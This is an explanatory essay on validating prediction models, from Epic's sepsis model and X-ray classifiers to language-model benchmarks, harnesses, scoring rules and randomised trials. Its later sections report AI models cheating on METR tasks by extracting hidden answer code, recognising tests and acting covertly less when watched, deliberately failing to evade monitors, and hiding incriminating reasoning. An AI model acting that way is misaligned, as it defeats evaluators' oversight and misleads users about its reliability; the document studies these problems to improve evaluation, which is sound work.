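Hospitals have learned from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, how much this variation can matter. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Epic's internal documents and other reported data gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations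 but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

In a reply that TechTarget printed, an Epic spokesperson objected that the team had not done the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that flagged too many patients. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold, but the lack of tuning might. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says its definition was imprecise because it relied on billing codes. With different definitions, S would point to the reference answer, and neither side's AUC would be evidence of how well the model predicts sepsis as the other side defines it.

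Later studies of the first version found large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* offers a partial explanation. It reports a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very ill.

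Epic released a second version in 2022, which each customer trains further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, but the results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
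|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The excluded patients developed sepsis within their first hour in hospital, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one. The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining patients. At this threshold, the model would detect about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

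The prediction interval for a fifth health system, calculated from the four AUCs, starts near 0.71. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at another system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 with the same definition of sepsis, and 0.85 and 0.94 with two other official definitions. It therefore varied almost as much across definitions as it had across hospitals in the four-system study.

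A model's AUC also depends on the mix of patients. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUC was 0.75. Much of the overall AUC of 0.89 may therefore come from separating people who soon went home from people who were seriously ill. A hospital that uses the model only on its wards should expect an AUC closer to 0.75. Patient mix may also help explain why Emory and MetroHealth, which had the shortest typical stays of the four systems, had the highest AUCs.

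### Thresholds that fail while the AUC holds

The score needed for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its sepsis cases, however good its AUC. Part of the difference may come from training the model separately at each site, which in effect produced four models. That is another reason not to share a threshold between sites.

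The AUC does not reveal a uniform shift in the scores because it reflects only their order, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. Suppose the pneumonia classifier's scores at Hospital A are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.272 for healthy patients and 0.528 for patients with pneumonia. With the threshold at 0.4, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the AUC is 0.965. Hospital B's scanners add 0.1 to every score.

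| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Sensitivity at 0.4 | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity at 0.4 | 90% | 61% |
| False alarms per 1,000 patients, 10% with pneumonia | 90 | 350 |

If the scanners lowered every score by 0.1 instead, the classifier would miss 39% of pneumonias. Moving the threshold by 0.1 in the same direction as the scores would fully correct either error, but someone would have to notice the shift first.

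Researchers would miss the change if they reported only the AUC from an external validation, or if they chose the best threshold using the new hospital's labels, as Zech and colleagues did. Roberts and colleagues therefore insist that researchers fix the threshold before applying the model to outside data, and suggest reporting how much sensitivity and specificity shift at each threshold.

A hospital that resets the threshold needs labelled cases. Without labels, it could adjust the threshold until the classifier flags the same share of patients as at Hospital A, but if pneumonia is really twice as common at Hospital B, the classifier would then miss many of the extra cases. The hospital should set the threshold on one labelled sample and measure sensitivity and specificity on another.

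### External and local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that external validation is not enough to show that a medical model is safe or useful, and that hospitals should validate models locally and repeatedly instead. Researchers tend to choose external datasets for their availability rather than their resemblance to the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. A good result is evidence about one facility during one period. Patients, equipment and treatment then change, and the vendor sells the model to hospitals unlike any in the test.

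Youssef and colleagues also highlight operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. For example, a model might use the time a doctor orders a blood test, and the meaning of that time depends on local routine. They doubt that such a model should work everywhere. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible.

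Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the outputs without showing them to clinicians, and compares those outputs with what happened to the patients. If necessary, developers adjust the model using these data. The hospital repeats the test at intervals for as long as it uses the model. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent test for more than five months and detected no decline in performance.

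Silent mode also keeps alerts from influencing the outcomes used to evaluate the model. Once clinicians see the alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues' 2026 study used. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The team thought this might have inflated the measured accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use. The problem is harder to avoid in later rounds of local validation, because the model is already in use by then.

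A first local test can be fairly small. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tested four chest X-ray classifiers on 410 images from a Canadian health system, about 1% of the number the system takes in a year. They chose 250 of the images at random and 160 because they were difficult, risky or of poor quality. Sensitivity was 20.7 points lower than the developers had reported (interval 13.5 to 29.1), and specificity was 10.5 points lower. Radiologists who reviewed the errors found some that were dangerous, such as a missed case of air trapped in the chest around the heart. A hospital that copies this method should estimate everyday accuracy from the random images alone and use the others to look for dangerous failures.

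Smaller repeated checks detect only large declines. If a hospital reviews 40 patients with pneumonia each month, a sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a fall to 85% could easily go unnoticed for months. Each adjusted version of the model also needs its own test.

Youssef and colleagues go too far when they suggest that external validation may not be necessary. A small hospital can't run a silent test of every product on the market, and results from elsewhere help it decide which ones to try. Tests at several sites also show how much performance varies between them. But the Epic results strongly support their main recommendation, because even a hospital that had read all the external validations would not have known which threshold to use.

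### Reporting standards and legal duties

A hospital can make these calculations only if researchers publish the necessary details. TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist asks authors, among other things, to describe the setting and the patients, define the outcome, explain how the evaluation data differ from the development data, and report performance with confidence intervals. It also covers variation between clusters such as hospitals. Both 2026 studies of the Epic model followed the guideline.

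PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers of such studies judge how well researchers developed a model, whether the evaluation is likely to be biased, and whether the study applies to their own patients and purpose. Its questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A study can report every item in TRIPOD+AI and still rate poorly on PROBAST+AI, because a clearly described sample can still be biased.

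Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for AI systems classified as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

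These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum accuracy or requires a separate test at every site, so a provider could declare to a customer an accuracy measured in hospitals with quite different patients.

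## Language models and agents: from benchmark scores to real use

Hospital B can test a classifier on a random sample of its own X-rays because its archive lists them all. Companies that want a language model to answer customers or repair software usually start instead from a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. It tests agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a program that runs code. An agent has to change a project's code to resolve each report or request. If an agent resolves 80% of the 500, a company may expect it to resolve about 80% of the company's own bug reports.

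The 500 tasks are a study population, like the X-rays in Hospital A's archive, and researchers chose them largely because they were easy to collect and score. Volunteers had already resolved each problem in public and written automatic tests for the solution, so nobody had to invent new tasks or mark answers by hand. This way of choosing tasks excluded private companies' bugs, problems the volunteers gave up on, and problems they couldn't test automatically.

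### Generalising without a list of tasks

The margin of error around a benchmark score doesn't cover differences between the benchmark's projects and a company's own code. A company that keeps records of its bug reports can correct for some of these differences by reweighting the benchmark results, for example by the size of the change each problem needs, as Hospital B could for hard X-rays. The correction fails if the company's problems also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how clearly people describe them.

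Nobody could calculate such weights for a claim as broad as "this agent can do software engineering", because there is no list of the world's programming tasks and no agreement on what counts as one task. The claim therefore depends on an argument that the benchmark's tasks resemble all other programming tasks in everything that affects success. An evaluator who narrows the claim to tasks that somebody has listed, such as the bug reports a company received last quarter, doesn't need that argument.

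*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of these, 12.3% consisted entirely of tasks from readily available datasets, and only 17.1% included any tasks drawn at random from a defined range. The choice of source can affect what a score predicts. AIME, a mathematics contest that developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on AIME would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

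### Leaked answers and faulty tests

To score an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a program applies the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that the rest of the project still works. The agent sees the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention.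 One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one description mentioned one fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that did exactly what was described in each task could fail all of them and score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have been hard to interpret. The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. Such an audit would miss most tests that accept wrong solutions, since models pass those.

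Public benchmarks are also prone to contamination, the leakage of test questions or answers into a model's training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution, so when a model's answers suggested it had memorized a task well, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini reproduced the exact fix, including the line numbers.

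This is good evidence that each model's training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. The effect could be large. Suppose an agent solves 85% of the 418 other tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 71%. If it had also learned the hidden requirements of half the faulty tasks in training, it would score 79% without being any better at programming. Something like this happened with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter from a later release of the software, which the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

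OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers found that the main fault in about 69 tasks was tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. Many of the other passes on broken tasks therefore probably came from lucky guesses at unstated requirements or from memory.

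The best check for contamination is a set of tasks newer than the model's training data. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model's ability to attack software, it built one such set from vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the model might have seen older ones in training. New tasks may be harder than old ones, and an evaluator can allow for this by testing an earlier model too, one whose training ended before either set appeared. Suppose the earlier model scores 60% on the old tasks and 55% on the new ones, while the latest model scores 90% and 70%. Difficulty then accounts for roughly 5 points of the latest model's 20-point drop, and contamination may account for the rest.

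### Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark with new questions and flawless marking can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure reasoning. A model can get an answer wrong because it reasoned badly, but also because it misread the problem, made an arithmetic error or wrote the number in a format the marking program didn't accept. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately. If a model solves 70% of the word problems but 98% of the same calculations written as equations, arithmetic explains few of its mistakes.

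In the review, 78.2% of benchmark makers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the ability in question, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately often. The review also excludes benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review, including many of those in their announcements.

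Psychologists check construct validity by comparing tests with one another, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their method to benchmarks. The simplest version assumes that model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and that its score on benchmark $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the strength of the link between the ability and the score, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. If scores and abilities are standardised and the errors are independent, two benchmarks $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$ across models. Two mathematics benchmarks that each have a strong link of 0.9 would therefore have a correlation of 0.81.

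A high correlation between tests of the same ability is evidence of convergent validity. But larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the evaluator also needs evidence of discriminant validity, meaning lower correlations with tests of other abilities. If scores on two mathematics tests correlate at 0.81 with each other and 0.80 with scores on a history quiz, they may reflect little more than model size. Contamination can also raise the correlation, because training data that contains one public benchmark probably contains others.

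A company that wants its bugs fixed doesn't need to know whether SWE-bench Verified measures "reasoning" if the benchmark's tasks are similar enough to its own. Construct validity matters most when someone uses a score on one kind of task to make a claim about another, for example when a developer cites a mathematics score as evidence that a model will be good at legal analysis.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

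The maintainers of a software project check more than whether a patch passes the tests. They also consider whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other code intact. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often maintainers' decisions differ from the test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

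The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with automatic tests (standard error 2.7). About half the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

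METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34% of a set of patches, the share of good ones is (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, using the same calculation as for the screening clinic's prevalence. The gap would then be larger than METR reports. However, some maintainers may have recognised patches that were already part of their project. In that case, 68% is too high and the models' scores should be somewhat higher.

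Maintainers rejected many of the patches over style, but they rejected others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. The results were much the same when a patch counted as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptance. METR also checked 27 tasks for the opposite error, where tests reject a patch that maintainers would accept, and found it in only one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests were too strict, but OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, and METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

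METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Newer models may do better, and the tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. The study does refute the assumption that an agent scoring 60% on the benchmark will produce acceptable work for 60% of similar problems without further help. A company can measure the difference for its own code by mixing agents' patches with those of its developers and having its usual reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote which.

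### The harness and the scoring rule

A language model can't take a test of this kind alone. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it can draw on at any moment) and collects its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, its best score was 99.9%. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do:

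| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes mainly from memory. With the standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one action to the next. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Without them, the model had to work out the game again before every action.

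OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its own products use. ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare models from different companies, and now publishes both results. The two results support different claims. The second column is more relevant to a company that uses Astra through OpenAI's products, provided its work resembles puzzle games. A company whose own software discards the model's reasoning may get results closer to those in the first. A score from one column is not comparable with another model's score from the other. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many news reports, admittedly including TNW's own, made this comparison when they set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness.

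An evaluator who builds a new harness can check it by reproducing a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, first reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with its own set-up. This guards against mistakes in the software, but the evaluator still has to run the test with the harness that people will use.

The rule for counting successes can matter even more than the harness. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, such as

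$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the horizon, since the chance is one half when $t = h$. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the data contain no lengths at which it usually fails, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

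| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. To see how they can differ so much, suppose the model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. A model probably cheats more often on tasks it can't solve, so discarding the attempts where it cheated leaves an easier set of tasks. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible.

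Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default for someone deciding whether to use the model, because a company that asks for working software gets nothing useful from a program that finds the answer key. An assessment of how dangerous the model could be might also need the other figures. The evaluator should choose the main rule before the test, as with Hospital B's rule for X-rays that its software cannot process, and publish how many attempts the rule affects.

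### Models that recognise a test

A test can use the right tasks, harness and scoring rule and still mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Suppose a model hides a mistake from its user in 5% of tasks when it takes the situation to be real, and in 1% when it takes it to be a test. It recognises 60% of the evaluator's tasks as tests, and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of

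$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 2.6\%,$$

while users will experience a rate of

$$0.05 \times 1\% + 0.95 \times 5\% = 4.8\%.$$

The rates would differ even if the two sets of tasks had identical content. An evaluator who knew which tests the model had recognised could correct the error by reweighting, unless the model had recognised every test. There would then be no unrecognised cases to reweight, just as Hospital A's data contained no children. It is therefore worth measuring models' tendency to recognise tests, which is called evaluation awareness.

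*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two measures. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being in a test, in its answer or written reasoning. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell test records from records of real use when asked. A third approach looks for signs that the model recognizes a test in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

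Several of the published rates come from tests of whether models act covertly against their developers' or users' wishes. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) introduces a study by OpenAI and Apollo, which specialises in such tests. Apollo's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* covers a later model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.) *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the AISI's figures for two of Anthropic's models, and *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview.

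| Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3, before and after training against covert actions | Mentions a test | 2.3%, 4.5% |
| o4-mini, before and after the same training | Mentions a test | 0.9%, 5.5% |
| Experimental OpenAI model, before and after training for capabilities | Mentions a test | 2%, 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | Shows awareness of an alignment test | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions a test | 11.0%, 2.3% |
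| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Identifies a test when asked afterwards | 12.5%, 45.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of recognition | about 29% of transcripts |

Rates from different studies aren't comparable, because some tests look more artificial than others. But the two rows for Claude Opus come from the same comparison. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than Opus 4.5 but was much better at identifying them, so an evaluator who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. A complete measure of recognition would also include how often each model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that calls everything a test would identify every test.

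Mentions of a test were also a poor guide to recognition in Mythos Preview. The model showed clear internal signs of recognition in 6.8% of its turns, but it mentioned the test in only about one in 23 of those turns. In another 0.8% of its turns it mentioned a test without clear internal signs, so the internal measure misses cases too. Internal measures can also pick up the topic of a text rather than recognition of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers reading the activations of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 for every model. Part of this separation may come from ordinary differences in subject or style, the same kind of shortcut that let a neural network identify a hospital from an X-ray.

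It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the study by Apollo and OpenAI, training reduced o3's covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases. The researchers could change the rate of covert actions by inserting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into models' reasoning, or by removing them. Recognition therefore probably explains some of the improvement. But o3's mentions of tests rose by only 2.2 percentage points, while its covert actions fell by 12.6, so recognition could explain most of the fall only if the model often recognised tests without mentioning it.

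Apollo first reported that GPT-5 deceived less when it mentioned a test, then withdrew the conclusion. The association appeared in the pooled data from all 24 test environments, but not consistently within each one. The environment was a confounder, as the hospital was for the pneumonia classifier, because in some environments the model both mentioned tests more often and deceived less than in others.

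Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models (which anyone can download). Anthropic reports in its 2026 system cards that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness and relies largely on related models as judges, whose agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested would give more direct evidence than any of these correlations.

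*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This was probably right, because a low rate of bad behaviour in those tests would have been impossible to interpret. But a model that seldom mentions tests may be no easier to assess, because it may recognise them without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there.

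Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in one set of tests that tried to get around its safety rules. The report adds that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. Evaluators can also replay real tasks. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

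Replaying real tasks makes the test harder to recognise from its subject matter, though the simulated surroundings may still reveal it. Replay also can't cover situations that don't yet occur in ordinary use, so an evaluator who wants to know what an agent would do with control of a power grid has to make up the scenario. The AISI case study notes that many serious risks arise only in tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it meets such a task.

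Evaluation awareness affects claims about what a model tends to do more than claims about what it can do. A correct proof shows that a model can produce one, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it could have failed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could fail on purpose without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors, but this doesn't show that it would do so without instruction.

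### What benchmark scores are still good for

Despite these problems, benchmarks are useful for comparing models. Rankings often hold up when absolute scores do not, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet, and a fault in one benchmark can't easily explain agreement across many different ones. For example, when its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unusable, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. Large gains are also more informative than small ones. A rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is too large for the broken tasks alone to explain, but a two-point difference between rival models could easily come from the harness or leaked answers.

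The ImageNet result is less reassuring about language models, however. Researchers had trained most of those image classifiers on the same photographs and evaluated them on the same test set, so any advantage from reusing that test set was probably similar for all of them. Developers of language models use different, mostly secret training data, so contamination may raise one company's scores much more than another's. Rankings can also depend on how the work is scored. In METR's study, 61 of GPT-5's patches and 60 of Claude Opus 4's passed the automatic tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

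Private test sets that their makers regularly replace reduce contamination, so they protect rankings better than public ones do, but they don't measure how often an agent will succeed on a particular company's work. A benchmark can help a company choose two or three agents to try, as published external validations help a hospital, but the company then needs to test them on a sample of its own tasks. It could randomly select 200 bug reports it received after the agents' training ended, run each agent with the harness its staff will use, and have its usual reviewers judge the patches. If the reviewers accept half of an agent's patches, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from the 80% the benchmark might have led the company to expect.

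## Testing whether using the system improves outcomes

Even if the company's reviewers accept half of an agent's patches, the company doesn't know whether its developers will finish their work sooner with the agent, because they will have to write its instructions, wait for it, and check and fix its patches. Hospital B has the same problem with its pneumonia flag. Each needs evidence for an effect claim, which means comparing outcomes with and without the system.

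### How an accurate system can fail to help

Physicians using a classifier may recognise fewer pneumonias than the classifier flags. Suppose Hospital B's emergency physicians recognise 80 of every 100 pneumonias on their own, and the classifier flags 90 (75 of the 80 they would catch and 15 of the 20 they would miss). If the physicians ignore flags they disagree with, they may act on only 6 of the 15 flagged cases they would have missed. If they also trust the classifier too much when there is no flag, they may dismiss 3 of the 5 unflagged cases they would otherwise have caught. They then recognise 80 + 6 − 3 = 83.

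*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read real chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

The flag also changes the order in which radiologists at Hospital B read X-rays, so moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer. If every X-ray takes equally long to read, the average wait stays the same. Using the flag then improves outcomes overall only if earlier reading helps patients with pneumonia more than the delay harms everyone else.

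Evaluators often don't test whether using a system improves outcomes. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated tools for building AI responsibly, such as checklists and software that measures unfairness. Most of the publications assessed whether the tools were easy to use, but not whether using them changed how people developed AI.

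### Designing a randomised trial

Hospital B could compare its patients before and after it installs the classifier, but a mild winter might explain any improvement. It could compare physicians who choose to use the flag with those who don't, but the physicians who choose it may be better physicians. A random draw avoids both problems because the groups it creates differ only by chance at the start.

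*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted mainly from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable, but most are long-established practice in other fields. Hospital B could apply them as follows.

The hospital first chooses the unit of randomisation, which can be patients, physicians or whole days. If it randomises patients, both groups share one queue. Suppose patients with pneumonia normally wait 60 minutes for a radiologist. With the system, flagged patients wait 30 minutes, but they overtake patients in the comparison group, who now wait 70. The trial shows a gain of 40 minutes, although the flag saved only 30. This is spillover, in which the treatment of one group affects the other. The hospital can largely prevent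 it by randomising whole days, but patients who come on the same day share staff and a wave of influenza, so their outcomes are correlated. With 20 patients a day and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the trial needs about twice as many patients as if it had randomised them individually.

The trial should compare using the flag with what the hospital would otherwise do, and keep everything else the same. If physicians get a faster image viewer along with the flag, the trial measures the combined effect of both.

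Next, the hospital names one main outcome, such as the time from arrival to the first antibiotic among patients with pneumonia. It must use the same method every day to decide who had pneumonia. If physicians diagnose more mild cases when they see a flag, the two groups of patients diagnosed with pneumonia will not be comparable. A panel could decide who had pneumonia by reviewing every patient's records later.

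Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. Hospital B can't blind its physicians, because they will see whether there are flags, but it can remove the flags from the records that the panel reviews. It can also give the statisticians data in which the groups are labelled only 1 and 2.

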